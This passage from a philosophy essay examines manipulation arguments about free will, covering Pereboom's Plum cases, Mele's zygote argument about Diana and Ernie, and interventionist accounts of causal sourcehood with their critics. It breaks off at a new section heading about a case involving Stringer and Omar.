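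This is less obvious than he suggests. Suppose a couple moved to Germany in 1933 so that their baby son would become a loyal Nazi, and he did. Few of us would excuse him and still blame the boy next door, whose parents had always lived there. Gudmunsen might reply that the couple's move was not the causal source of what their son did, or that the Nazis indoctrinated him. But the boy next door went to the same school, so if indoctrination excuses one of them, it excuses both.

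### Forty years' delay

Pereboom's main argument about Case 2 relies on our having excused Plum in Case 1. He thinks it would be unprincipled to excuse Plum when the scientists act a few seconds before his decision but blame him just because they acted forty years before it.

Pereboom is right that the passage of time makes no difference by itself. Someone who uses a slow poison is as much a murderer as someone who uses a quick one. But in forty years, unlike in a few seconds, Plum can notice that his students avoid him, listen to his wife's complaints, and try to change or decide not to bother. Cohen lists the ability to develop one's moral character over time among the conditions that compatibilists have proposed, and the Plum of Case 2 might have had decades to use it. Pereboom can add that the programming determined what Plum made of these opportunities, but this appeals to determinism,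 and compatibilists deny that determinism excuses anyone.

According to Gudmunsen, John Martin Fischer treats the two cases differently for another reason. Fischer thinks that in Case 1 the process that leads Plum to kill White is not Plum's own. In Case 2, he thinks it can be Plum's own even though neuroscientists set it up, because Plum had no earlier way of reasoning for them to override.

We rarely say that a man's bad temper belongs to someone else because he acquired it in childhood, before he could object. Scientists can make Plum responsible for his selfishness in a similar way, by programming it at birth, when he is least able to resist, though this may seem unfair.

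### McKenna's hard line

McKenna agrees with Pereboom that the four cases do not differ in any relevant way, but he reasons in the opposite direction. He starts with Case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary man who commits murder in a deterministic world. McKenna says it is not clear at the outset that Plum isn't responsible in this case. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it is also not clear that Plum isn't responsible in Case 2, or even in Case 1.

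This is a modest conclusion. It does not establish that Plum deserves blame, but it means Pereboom cannot simply assume that he doesn't.

As Caruso explains, Pereboom replies that there are two ways of being undecided about Case 4. One person may think nothing further could settle the question, while another is still looking for considerations that might. Pereboom thinks the second attitude is the rational one to begin with. For someone who has it, thinking about manipulation may make it clearer that the man in Case 4 is not responsible. We therefore cannot assume that her initial uncertainty will last when she considers Case 1.

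But an open-minded person should also let her view of Case 4 affect her view of Case 1. If she is fairly sure that ordinary murderers are to blame, and much less sure what to think about people whom neuroscientists have altered, she might reasonably give up her first reaction to Case 1. Pereboom's reply saves his argument from refutation but doesn't give her a reason to revise one judgment rather than the other.

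If McKenna's hard line is right, Gudmunsen's exception for the murder fails. Plum can be as responsible for killing White as for visiting his colleague, and we do not need to know how often his selfishness prevails. The hard line is easier to accept about Case 2 than about Case 1, where the scientists intervene at the last moment, and Fischer shows that one can take it on Case 2 alone.

### Whether Plum decides to kill White

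The compatibilist Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum isn't to blame in Case 1 because he doesn't really decide to kill White.

According to the standard theory of action, people do something intentionally only if their own mental states, such as desires or intentions, cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of a climber shows why the way they cause it matters. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire causes him to let go, but he does not let go intentionally.

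The causal route from intention to behaviour can also be deviant when it passes through another person. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who detects someone's intention to move and chooses to produce the nerve impulses that carry it out. The person's body moves as they intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. John Bishop calls this "heteromesial causal deviance", and philosophers widely agree that the movement in such cases is not the person's own intentional action.

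Buckareff thinks Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the scientists, who know this, make sure that his deliberation ends in an intention to kill her. On Buckareff's account, an agent must form an intention in response to reasons and then guide the process until he has carried it out. Plum forms the intention to make up his mind, but the scientists guide the process. In Case 4 nobody else guides it, so he makes his own decision even if determinism is true.

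Pereboom points out that outside influences often leave our agency intact. Learning that the home team has lost can make someone more selfish for a while, but he still makes his own decisions. Buckareff answers that nobody is steering the disappointed fan towards a particular outcome.

This is a good answer if the scientists are steering Plum while he deliberates. But in the 2014 version, they press the button just before he starts to reason, and they do nothing more in the story. Buckareff reports this, but when he redescribes the case he has them intervene after Plum has begun deciding. If they only make him more selfish beforehand, he seems to do the deliberating himself, just as the fan does. They do know and intend what he will decide, but that may not be enough to make the decision theirs. A salesman may know exactly which remark will persuade a customer to buy a car, but the customer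 still makes the decision.

Buckareff does not extend his argument to Case 2. He is unsure whether compatibilists should excuse Plum there, and he finds McKenna's hard line attractive. He concedes that Pereboom could start from Case 2, but thinks the argument gets its intuitive force from Case 1. Demetriou, however, reports that Pereboom considers Case 2 alone a sufficient counterexample to the usual compatibilist conditions.

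Buckareff's reasoning seems to imply that Plum in Case 2 does decide to kill White. The scientists acted before Plum had any intentions, so none of his intentions could take effect through theirs. It also need not matter that other people installed part of Plum's mind, since Buckareff allows that a prosthetic device can help a man with brain damage make decisions that are still his own.

Buckareff also gives the example of a surgeon who implants a device that intervenes in someone's actions to carry out the surgeon's wishes. The device undermines agency just as the surgeon's own intervention would. His argument would therefore apply if the scientists put a chip in the baby Plum's brain that did nothing for forty years, then took over his deliberation when he wondered what to do about White. Pereboom would be right that the delay is irrelevant for this chip. But Case 2 is different, because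 Plum's selfishness is active before he thinks about White and also affects how he treats his wife and his students.

This comparison is a problem for the view that Plum is less autonomous the more of his behaviour his programming explains. The man with the chip is far from being a designed agent, because the chip explains only one thing he does. Yet he has a better excuse for the murder than Plum does. Plum's selfishness explains much more of his behaviour, and for that reason it looks more like part of his character.

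## Ernie: a zygote assembled for one act or for a whole life

Plum's programmers alter an existing baby and make him worse at weighing other people's interests. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele instead describes a designer who makes the agent's first cell, which grows into a man who reasons extremely well.

The designer is Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, and works out that a zygote with a particular constitution, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She therefore assembles that zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that a certain act would be best, and performs it. He is healthy, well informed and uncoerced, and has excellent self-control. If he has any unsheddable values, they play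 no part in motivating the act. He therefore meets the conditions that Mele proposes to compatibilists as sufficient for acting freely.

Mele doesn't say what the act is. Suppose Ernie, the treasurer of a village cricket club, moves the club's savings into his own account.

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story. In outline:

1. Because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
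2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any ordinary human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism precludes freedom and responsibility.

An incompatibilist might support premise 1 by saying that Diana deliberately caused Ernie's behaviour, much as engineers program a robot's responses. Mele supports premise 2 by imagining another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the usual way, and the resulting Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, what else existed at the time, or what the laws of nature are. Mele finds premise 2 hard to avoid, so he advises compatibilists to deny premise 1. He is undecided about premise 1 himself, and so about the conclusion.

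### One act or all of them

Diana wanted only one thing from Ernie, but according to premise 1 he is not responsible for anything. One could reply that Diana's plan excuses him at most for the theft, and that he still deserves thanks for helping a neighbour move house. Mele soon blocks this reply by supposing that Diana planned all of Ernie's acts.

This greatly increases how much Diana's purpose explains. In the original story it explains the theft and whatever led up to it, much as the hypnotist's purpose explains Larry's bank robbery. In the modified story it explains everything Ernie does. On Gudmunsen's rule Ernie is designed in both stories, because Diana made him from nothing and so gave him his only function. But if we judge by how much of his behaviour that function explains, the two stories are very different.

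Yet Ernie's life may be exactly the same in both stories, because the same zygote in the same universe becomes the same man, who robs the same club and helps the same neighbour. Schlosser points out in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that Diana's creation of the zygote is a cause of all Ernie's acts, even if she cares about only one. Suppose Ernie also once kicked a dog. Anyone who blames him for this in the original story but excuses him in the modified one must think it matters whether Diana, years before, wanted him to kick it.

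Incompatibilists do not need the modification. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mickelson (2015) quotes a template from Mele in which the manipulated agent is not responsible for one particular act, and that act does not differ significantly from any apparently free act in a deterministic universe. If Ernie is not responsible for the theft, and other people's acts in such a universe are not significantly different, then those people are not responsible for anything either. The claim about a single act is also easier to accept, because it concerns only what Diana set out to achieve.

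Patrick Todd (2013) weakens premise 1 in another way. According to Schlosser, Todd would drop the words about how the zygote was created and keep only the claim that Ernie is not free or responsible, because incompatibilists may want to explain this in different ways. That makes the premise easier to defend, but since it no longer mentions Diana's contribution, it can't help us decide how large that contribution has to be.

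### What the zygote guarantees

Diana's plan cannot fail, but the zygote, like Plum's programming, guarantees the act only in the right circumstances. Her case is therefore a less ideal example than it seems of the view that a designer removes an agent's responsibility for an act when the designer's intervention guarantees it.

Schlosser emphasises that the zygote, a single cell, has very few properties compared with everything Ernie will encounter in thirty years, so Diana has to choose a cell that suits circumstances that are already determined. Schlosser contrasts her with a Diana who watches over Ernie as he grows up and keeps adjusting his surroundings. Mele's Diana does nothing after creating the zygote, so she depends entirely on the rest of the universe behaving as she calculated.

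Let Z be Diana's assembly of the zygote, C everything else about the universe at that moment, L the laws of nature, and A the theft. Determinism implies that Z, C and L together guarantee A. Z alone does not guarantee A, and neither do Z and L together.

If a designer removed responsibility only by being a sufficient cause of the act, the zygote Z would have to guarantee the act A by itself. Diana would then not remove Ernie's responsibility, and neither would any other designer, because they all rely on the laws of nature and the agent's surroundings. Even a scientist who moves someone's arm by stimulating the brain needs working nerves and muscles. A soft-liner therefore needs a weaker standard that some designers meet.

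The obvious alternative is to require only sufficiency in the circumstances, with C and L held fixed. Diana passes this test for everything Ernie does, but so do people who have not designed anyone. Suppose Mary conceives an Ernie in the ordinary way, but he has a genetic fault that would kill him at nine. A doctor corrects it in the embryo, and at thirty he steals the cricket club's savings. Given C and L, the doctor's edit guarantees the theft, because it keeps Ernie alive and C and L fix everything else the theft requires, yet nobody would excuse him because a doctor once saved his life.

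Requiring that the intervention also be necessary for the theft does not help, because the edit was necessary too. We could set the edit aside, as with the cancer-resistant person, because it explains only why Ernie was alive to steal. But that abandons the test, because we would be judging the intervention by what it explains instead of what it guarantees. Diana's work also explains why her Ernie is alive, so we would still have to separate that from whatever she contributed to his choice.

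The doctor and Diana also had different aims, since Diana meant Ernie to take the money and the doctor only meant him to live.

### Whether Diana's intention matters

John Martin Fischer doesn't think her intention makes any difference. *The Zygote Argument remixed* starts with John and Mary, a couple who conceive Ernie despite using contraception properly. Thirty years later, in a deterministic universe, Ernie performs his act while meeting whatever conditions compatibilists favour. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, and finds it obvious that his parents' use of contraception is irrelevant.

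Fischer then changes the story a little at a time. First the couple want a baby, then a baby of a quite specific kind. Next they choose when to have sex, believing that the timing will make their son behave in a certain way. Finally, they intend the very act that he performs at thirty. Fischer does not see how any of this could affect Ernie's responsibility so many years later. It also cannot matter whether one person or two have the intention, so Diana can take the couple's place.

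Fischer describes a similar case in which a fertility clinic uses a random-number generator to pick which woman will receive a zygote, and a robot with no mental states implants it in Mary. If Diana sneaks in and implants it herself, with detailed plans for Ernie, Fischer thinks Ernie is no less responsible than if the robot had done it.

Fischer concludes that people who start with Diana will tend to excuse Ernie, and people who start with John and Mary will tend to hold him responsible. Since he sees no independent reason to start with either, he calls the result a "Dialectical Stalemate". It does not prove compatibilism, but he thinks it should reassure anyone who already has good reasons to be a compatibilist. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer still maintains that compatibilists can answer Mele's argument, although he agrees with Mele that an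 agent's history matters to responsibility. These views are consistent because Fischer's historical condition concerns how Ernie came to see himself, not what anyone wanted before Ernie existed.

One of Fischer's seemingly gradual changes is large, however. John and Mary only believe that their timing will settle what their son does, whereas Diana knows that her design will settle what Ernie does. Replacing the couple with Diana adds an ability to make the intention come true, and someone who thinks that this ability excuses Ernie can accept every earlier step. In the clinic story, Diana does have the relevant knowledge, but a reader who excuses Mele's Ernie may well excuse this one too.

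Robyn Repko Waller's reply centres on the success of Diana's intention. As Schlosser notes, she rejects premise 2 by appealing to Diana's "effective intentions" and to a general principle about blame. Roughly, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if someone else intends it and intervenes to bring it about, unless the first person deliberately got the other to intend it. Because the principle requires an intervention, Ernie would be no less blameworthy if Diana had found the zygote already formed, seen what it would lead to and left it alone.

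Waller offers something like a sliding scale, on which an agent deserves less blame the more of the agent's conduct another person intended and brought about. On this view, a friend who suggests a murder to a man already about to commit it barely reduces the man's blame. Diana's work settles everything Ernie does, and Waller thinks this reduces his blame significantly, though she leaves room for compatibilists who think it reduces his blame to nothing.

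Her supporting example does not quite fit Ernie. She says a girl whose mother trained her to shoplift deserves less blame than a first-time thief because the training makes it harder for her to resist. But Ernie does not find honesty any harder than his twin in the universe without Diana does, since they have the same brain and face the same temptations. If difficulty is what excuses the trained shoplifter, it excuses both Ernie and his twin or neither of them. It is also unclear why Diana's plans for what Ernie eats at breakfast should reduce his blame for the theft.

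Merely reducing Ernie's blame may not satisfy compatibilists. According to *Manipulation and mitigation*, Todd has argued that incompatibilists need to show only that manipulation reduces responsibility, and Hannah Tierney has replied that compatibilists can accept some reduction. Waller can accept a reduction for Ernie without accepting one for everyone, but only because she denies premise 2.

Schlosser also denies premise 2, but he appeals to how Diana fits Ernie's zygote to his surroundings. He compares Ernie with Eduard, who comes into existence normally and grows up without Diana's help. She knows Eduard would make and break a promise in certain circumstances, and she arranges them. Schlosser thinks Eduard is still to blame, because he is already the sort of person who would do this, and the circumstances merely bring it out.

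Other circumstances shape a person's character. Some do so in childhood, when the person is not responsible for the result, and others do so later, when the person is partly responsible. Schlosser thinks that if Diana arranged only some of these circumstances, Eduard's responsibility would depend on the details. If she arranged all of them so that Eduard would perform certain acts, Schlosser thinks he would not be responsible. He says Ernie is not responsible either, because Diana chose a zygote to fit everything that would ever happen to him.

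This proposal addresses how much a designer must do, and it sensibly gives more weight to what forms a character than to what merely brings it out. But Schlosser's verdict on a designer who arranges everything rests on his own intuition, and he leaves many cases undecided. If Diana arranges all of Eduard's childhood except one summer with his aunt, it is hard to believe that the summer makes him responsible. Ernie's twin also fits his surroundings as exactly as Ernie does. The only difference is that nobody planned the twin's fit, so Fischer can ask again why the plan matters.

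Our reaction to Ernie may partly reflect what we think of Diana, who would be in no position to blame him for a theft she arranged. Todd later used this to defend incompatibilism, arguing that the best explanation for her lack of standing is that Ernie is not blameworthy. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* replies on behalf of compatibilists that something else explains it better. That reply could be right, since a boy who dares his brother to steal a bicycle cannot decently scold him afterwards, but their parents can.

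### What makes Ernie unfree

Kearns asks what is supposed to explain Ernie's lack of freedom. If the answer is determinism, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept premise 1. If it is determinism combined with Diana's manipulation, determinism is not enough by itself, and ordinary people in deterministic universes differ from Ernie in the way premise 2 denies.

The remaining possibility is that Diana's manipulation is enough by itself to make Ernie unfree. To test this, Kearns describes an indeterministic universe in which, because of how Diana made him, Ernie has a small chance every few seconds of becoming incapacitated. He does everything she planned unless he is incapacitated, and by luck he never is. Even if we think this Ernie is unfree, the past and the laws of nature do not determine what he does, so Mele's reason for comparing him with ordinary people in a deterministic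 universe no longer applies.

An incompatibilist could follow Todd and give no explanation, relying only on the intuition that Ernie is not free. Kearns replies with deterministic stories in which Diana's plan goes wrong or she has none. In one, she miscalculates and Ernie leads a completely different life. In another, he learns of her plan and rebels against it. Kearns also describes one in which Ernie carries out the plan out of gratitude to her for creating him. Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call any of these Ernies unfree.

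The rebel's case also shows why sufficiency in the circumstances does not explain our reactions. Given C and L, the zygote that Diana bungled guarantees everything the rebel does, just as the successful one guarantees everything Ernie does. If we blame the rebel and excuse Ernie, how closely each life matches Diana's plan must be influencing us.

Schlosser reports Todd's reply to Kearns that Diana's role can help us see that Ernie is not responsible, even if it is not why he isn't responsible. A dye can similarly reveal bacteria that were already on a microscope slide. But Schlosser objects that if the part of the story that prompts our judgment is not what makes it true, we have reason to doubt the judgment. We could check the dye's result by looking for the bacteria in some other way. For Ernie, we could remove Diana's successful plan from the story and see whether he still seems unfree.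 He probably would not seem unfree to most people who are not already incompatibilists.

Mickelson, who published the earlier soft-line reply to Pereboom under the name Demetriou, objects to the argument's logic. The claim that determinism "precludes" responsibility means that people lack responsibility because of determinism. She thinks the premises show at most that determinism and responsibility never occur together. That could be true because nobody is responsible in any universe, for a reason unrelated to determinism.

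Mickelson finds a possible reason in the work of Galen Strawson, who argues that people could be truly responsible only if they had created themselves from nothing. Nobody can do that, whatever the laws of nature are, so everyone's basic makeup is a matter of luck. Mickelson suggests that this luck might best explain why Ernie is not responsible. Determinism may only make the luck easier to see, by letting us trace the theft back to a cell that Ernie did not choose. An incompatibilist who attributes Ernie's lack of responsibility to determinism would need a further argument that determinism explains it better than luck does.

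Mele's 2013 version of the argument concludes only that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. In her abstract for *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mickelson says Mele changed the conclusion after she criticised the original at a 2012 workshop in Budapest. She accepts that the new version is valid.

Mickelson's objection also depends on how we read premise 1, which begins with "because". Kearns takes the premise to offer an explanation of some kind, while Mickelson cites Mele's statements that he was not singling out determinism. Either way, her objection does little to help compatibilists. Most of them believe that people in a deterministic universe can be responsible, and the revised conclusion denies this without saying why. They can also reject the rival explanation, since few of them thought that responsibility required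 creating oneself from nothing.

Mickelson's point also applies to claims about design. Even if everyone agreed that Ernie is not responsible when Diana plans his whole life, the extent of her planning might not be the reason. If the reason is that he did not choose his own makeup, he would be no more responsible if she had planned only one act, or if John and Mary had conceived him by accident.

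## The scientists or the agent: which cause explains the act best

If we hold everything else in the universe fixed, Diana's assembly of the zygote guarantees Ernie's theft, but so does the work of a doctor who once saved his life. In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed distinguishing such causes by letting other conditions vary and seeing which cause remains most reliably linked to the act. If that cause is the agent's own decision, he can be responsible. If it is a manipulator's action, he is less responsible or not responsible at all. This is a soft-line reply, because it is meant to excuse Ernie but not his naturally conceived twin.

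### Causes and interventions

Deery and Nahmias rely on interventionism, a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The common-sense idea behind it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if one thing really causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second.

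Interventionists treat each possible cause as a variable that can take different values. For example, a switch can be up or down, and a lamp can be on or off. An intervention moves the switch and changes nothing else except what the switch itself affects. If this would turn the lamp off, the switch is a cause of the lamp's being on.

Deery and Nahmias apply this to a version of Ernie's story in which Diana's man, Manny, finds a wallet containing $500 and keeps the money. His naturally conceived counterpart, Danny, does the same. If Manny had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it, so his decision is a cause of his keeping the money. Diana's decision is also a cause, because without it he would not have kept the money. To decide between them, we need to compare their strength.

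### The causal source of an act

Deery and Nahmias make the comparison in terms of causal invariance, which is the extent to which a causal link continues to hold when other things change. A link can do well in either of two ways, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (2020), call reliability and stability:

1. **Reliability.** Keep the circumstances as they are and change the cause. A link is more reliable if it predicts the effect over a wider range of such changes.
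2. **Stability.** Now change the circumstances. A link is more stable if it still predicts the effect over a wider range of circumstances.

A dimmer switch is reliable if every position gives a predictable brightness. It is stable if it also works in cold weather and with other bulbs.

The causal source of an act is whichever of its actual causes has the strongest link to it by both standards. Two causes can tie, and Deery and Nahmias say that the people concerned may then share responsibility.

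Having decided to keep the money, Danny would have kept it whatever the weather or the colour of the wallet, though perhaps not if a police officer had appeared. His parents' decision to have a child led to the same act only because thirty years of other events went as they did. Danny's decision is therefore more stably linked to the act than his parents' decision is, which makes him the causal source.

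Manny's decision has exactly as stable a link to the theft as Danny's, but Diana, who manipulates Manny, is a rival candidate for the causal source. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, recounts Deery and Nahmias's example of a man whose sister phones just as he is about to find a wallet. The call would distract an ordinary man, but Diana would have foreseen it and arranged for Manny to turn his phone off earlier in the day. Since she would have got round almost any obstacle, her decision has a more stable link to the theft than Manny's does. The two decisions are equally reliable, so the greater stability of Diana's makes her the causal source.

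The comparison also correctly places the blame on the man who steals, not on the doctor who saved his life as a child, even though the doctor's work was sufficient for the theft in the circumstances. Saving a child's life leads to a theft thirty years later only in very special circumstances, while the grown man's decision to steal would lead to one in many.

### Gudmunsen's version

Gudmunsen adopts this account with one restriction, because he thinks a causal source outside an agent does not always excuse that agent. Tierney and Glick describe a driver who crashes because he is culpably distracted and there is a pothole in the road. If either factor had been absent, he would not have crashed. The pothole may have the more stable link to the crash, but the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore lets a causal source excuse someone only if it is another agent's action, a condition he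 calls Agentless Sources.

He reaches this view by removing the intention from Waller's principle about Diana. He does so partly because people can manipulate others as a foreseen side effect and partly because Fischer's series of cases persuades him. He concludes that an accidental intervention can undermine autonomy as much as a deliberate one.

Suppose a nurse gives a newborn the wrong drug by mistake, and the drug makes him selfish for life. If her mistake is the causal source of something he does at forty, Gudmunsen has to excuse him, just as if she had given him the drug on purpose. But Gudmunsen would not excuse a man whose selfishness came from a mutation. Fischer finds it "completely obscure" why the involvement of an agent with no relevant intentions should matter, and it is hard to see how Gudmunsen can answer him. Gudmunsen's own examples are of agents who arrange other people's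 situations, which people usually do on purpose.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will affects our responsibility. They say the typical problem cases for these views are those in which a natural force does what a manipulator would have done. Gudmunsen's version is more exposed to this problem than Waller's because it does not require intention, and an agent who changes someone by accident is much like a natural force.

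The other agent's wants still matter indirectly. Deery and Nahmias think agents are causal sources more often than other things are, because agents plan and adapt to circumstances. Gudmunsen uses the same idea to distinguish the two versions of Ernie's story. In the first, Diana wants only the theft and otherwise gives Ernie the features he would have had naturally, so she is the causal source of the theft but not of most of what he does. In the second, she wants all his acts and is the causal source of all of them.

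This helps with the case of the dog that Ernie kicked. If a passer-by had been about to stop him, the Diana who wanted the kick would have planned around the passer-by, and the Diana who didn't care would not. So Diana's link to the kick is stronger if she wanted it, even if Ernie's life is the same in both cases. Gudmunsen can accept this without making intention a separate condition, since on his view her wishes matter only because they affect what she would have done in other circumstances.

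### Plum in ten circumstances

We can illustrate the comparison with invented numbers for Plum's murder of White. Suppose there are ten versions of the circumstances. One matches the story. In others it is snowing, Plum has a cold, White has a guest, or a police car is parked outside. For simplicity, suppose also that the possible causes are equally reliable, and that in all ten versions White lives if Plum decides against killing her or if the scientists leave him alone. Then we only need to count how often she dies when each cause is present.

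We start with Plum's own decision. In each version, we suppose he decides to kill White, and we ignore any help the scientists might give. He succeeds in seven versions. In the other three, the guest puts him off, the police car frightens him, or White has moved abroad.

Next, two teams of scientists give Plum the same programming at birth. One team then goes home. Its programming leads to the killing in only two of the ten versions, because in the others a selfish Plum finds an easier way to get what he wants, such as spreading a rumour about White. The other team stays and corrects him whenever he wavers. If the guest puts him off on Thursday, they make him try again on Friday. Their intervention leads to the killing in nine versions, and fails only when White has moved abroad.

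| Possible causal source | Killings in ten circumstances (invented) | Compared with Plum's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plum's own decision | 7 | |
| Scientists who program him once | 2 | Weaker, so Plum can be responsible |
| Scientists who keep correcting him | 9 | Stronger, so Plum has an excuse |

The team that goes home is much like the one in Pereboom's Case 2, where Gudmunsen thinks Plum is not responsible for the murder. With these numbers, Plum has no excuse under Gudmunsen's own condition. Gudmunsen remarks that the neuroscientists are fallible, whereas Diana is effectively omniscient. He thinks this makes them more like real designers, but the more fallible they are, the less likely they are to be the causal source of what Plum does.

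Other numbers would not easily change this result. If the programming works only by leading Plum to make one decision, it cannot produce the killing in more circumstances than that decision does. The scientists explain the killing better than Plum does only if they can do something more when his decision fails to produce it, or if they know the circumstances beforehand and program him to suit them. Deery and Nahmias accept this consequence. According to Tierney and Glick, Deery and Nahmias would hold Manny responsible if Diana could not ensure that he kept the money.

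The result for the other team is harder to accept. Suppose nothing goes wrong on the night, so the team never needs to correct Plum. It has then done exactly what the first team did, and Plum has had the same thoughts. He is excused in this story and blamed in the first only because this team would have corrected him if he had wavered. Since he didn't waver, it is hard to see why their readiness to step in should excuse him.

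### Which circumstances count

The figures also depend on which ten circumstances we choose. Suppose we replace four circumstances in which the watchful team succeeded with four in which its laboratory loses power. The team now brings about the killing in five of the ten. If Plum's own decision would still lead to the killing in seven, he becomes the causal source, although nothing about the actual murder has changed.

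Deery and Nahmias count only "relevant" changes in the circumstances, so a power cut might not qualify. Giving more weight to circumstances that were likely to arise would be sensible, but it would make Plum's excuse depend partly on how likely a power cut was.

The cause raises a similar problem. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, proposes a rival account on which someone is responsible for an effect only if she is the earliest source of robust causation over it, through an action that served her long-term interests. Tierney and Glick report that he takes a hard line on Manny because Diana acted thirty years before the theft and could not have ensured that Manny would still keep the money if it happened to rain that day. They reply that in a universe where it was always going to rain, Diana would have known this and adjusted her plan slightly.

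They disagree because they hold different things fixed. Her link to the theft may be quite weak if we keep the zygote she actually made and change the weather, but it is very strong if we keep only her decision to bring about the theft and let her choose another zygote to suit the weather. The choice of what to hold fixed also affects the result for the scientists who program Plum once. Their actual programming leads to the killing in two cases out of ten, but their decision to have White killed might have succeeded every time if they had known which circumstances to expect and adjusted the programming to fit.

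Real designers cannot adjust their work so exactly. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that nobody could do what Diana does in a universe with laws like ours, even a deterministic one. They imagine a line of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall, and the last one hits a switch that lights a sign. Just as you push the first domino, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Since no information travels faster than light, you could not have known about the flare when you pushed the domino. Torek points out that, for the same reason, Diana would need to know the state of everything within thirty light-years to guarantee an act thirty years later.

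In that paper Deery and Nahmias stand by their earlier account but do not rely on it, though the two arguments fit together. If designers who act only once can never be sure of a distant act, they will usually be more like the team that went home than like Diana, and their creatures will usually be the causal sources of what they do.

### The mafia boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she poisons the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. She could have chosen a different method or day, and each choice would have predicted how the enemy died. The boss could decide little more than whether to hire someone, and whom, so her decision has the more reliable link to the murder. His decision has the more stable link, because a cold or a favourite film on television might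 have put her off if she were killing for fun, but not when she was being paid. If she had failed, he could also have hired someone else.

Deery and Nahmias do not explain how to weigh one standard against the other. If the causal source must rank first on both, this murder has no causal source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible. If ranking first or tying for first on one standard is enough, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible, which seems right. But Manny ties with Diana on reliability, so he would also be a causal source of his theft, and the soft-line reply would fail.

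Using reliability alone would excuse the boss because his decision could take fewer forms than the assassin's, which is an odd reason to excuse him. Using stability alone would excuse the assassin and perhaps the distracted driver. Restricting sources to agents does not obviously help, because Tierney and Glick add a lorry driver who is driving safely but whose heavy vehicle has a more stable link to the crash.

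Gudmunsen mentions these technical problems and says they seem resolvable in principle, but he does not try to resolve them. He might answer the lorry example by saying that his condition concerns the source of a person's action, and the lorry driver did not make the other man drive distractedly. The assassin example is a more serious problem. If stability determines the causal source, the boss's order is the source of her killing the man, so she cannot be responsible for it. Gudmunsen could point out that the boss's readiness to hire other assassins makes the victim's death more certain, but not that she will be the killer. But her fee still makes her go through with the killing in circumstances where she would otherwise have stayed at home.

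We might count the boss's offer among the assassin's own reasons, which would make her decision at least as stable as his. Tierney and Glick reply that her decision would then be the stronger cause by both standards, and the boss would escape blame. They also suspect that defining the variables this way already relies on a view about who is responsible, which the comparison was meant to settle. They conclude that we may learn how best to prevent a crash or a murder by finding its strongest cause, but not whom to blame.

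Torek, writing later, does not try to settle this dispute, but he makes a point in their favour. The strongest source of an act need not be its only source, and when several people pursue a goal together, usually all of them are responsible, not just one. He thinks Diana threatens Ernie's freedom because her control does not depend on how he deliberates. If Ernie were going to reason differently, she would have used other motives to get the same theft. The scientists who keep correcting Plum have this kind of control, but those who program him once and leave do not.

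### Strong causes that come second

Choosing a single best explanation also works badly when two causes are nearly tied. Suppose Plum's decision leads to the killing in seven circumstances out of ten. If the scientists' actions also lead to it in seven, he may share responsibility with them. If theirs lead to it in eight, he has a complete excuse under Gudmunsen's condition, and if they lead to it in six, he has none. Such a small difference should not change his responsibility this much, especially when the figures depend on a debatable choice of circumstances.

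Letting responsibility come in degrees doesn't solve the problem if the degree depends on the strength of a man's own link to his act, because Manny's link is as strong as Danny's and he would be just as responsible. Dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among all the sources would make Manny less responsible, since Diana would have a large share. Tierney and Glick object that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together, and the boss's large share would reduce the assassin's blame in the same way.

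A designer can also explain most of an act without being its causal source. Suppose the scientists' programming leads to the killing in six circumstances, and without it Plum would never have thought of killing anyone. The scientists explain almost entirely why he became a murderer, but his decision is still the causal source because it leads to the killing in seven. A weak cause can also be the causal source. If Plum is so absent-minded that a decision to kill White would succeed in only one circumstance, scientists whose programming makes him try repeatedly could be the causal source by succeeding in two. The causal source is the cause that ranks highest, so being the source does not measure how much the designer explains.

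Gudmunsen still needs a threshold when he turns from single acts to the whole agent. He says that someone fails to be responsible in general only if other agents are the causal sources of "a sufficient proportion" of what they do, but he does not say what proportion is sufficient. To reach any large proportion, designers would have to be able to secure most of the agent's acts one by one, as Diana can when she plans Ernie's whole life. The scientists who make Plum selfish and then leave may explain much of his conduct for the next forty years without being the causal source of any of it.

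## Omar: an influence that makes an act likely without fixing it

The scientists who program Plum and then leave cannot be sure that he will kill White. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* describes a man, Stringer, who is just as unsure that his victim will die, but who programs nobody. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar, an armed robber, believes the death was an accident. Based on Omar's character, Stringer puts the probability that Mouzone will die if Omar learns the truth at 0.8. Stringer tells Omar the truth. Omar now wants revenge. He could resist this desire, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

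### Two people to blame for one killing

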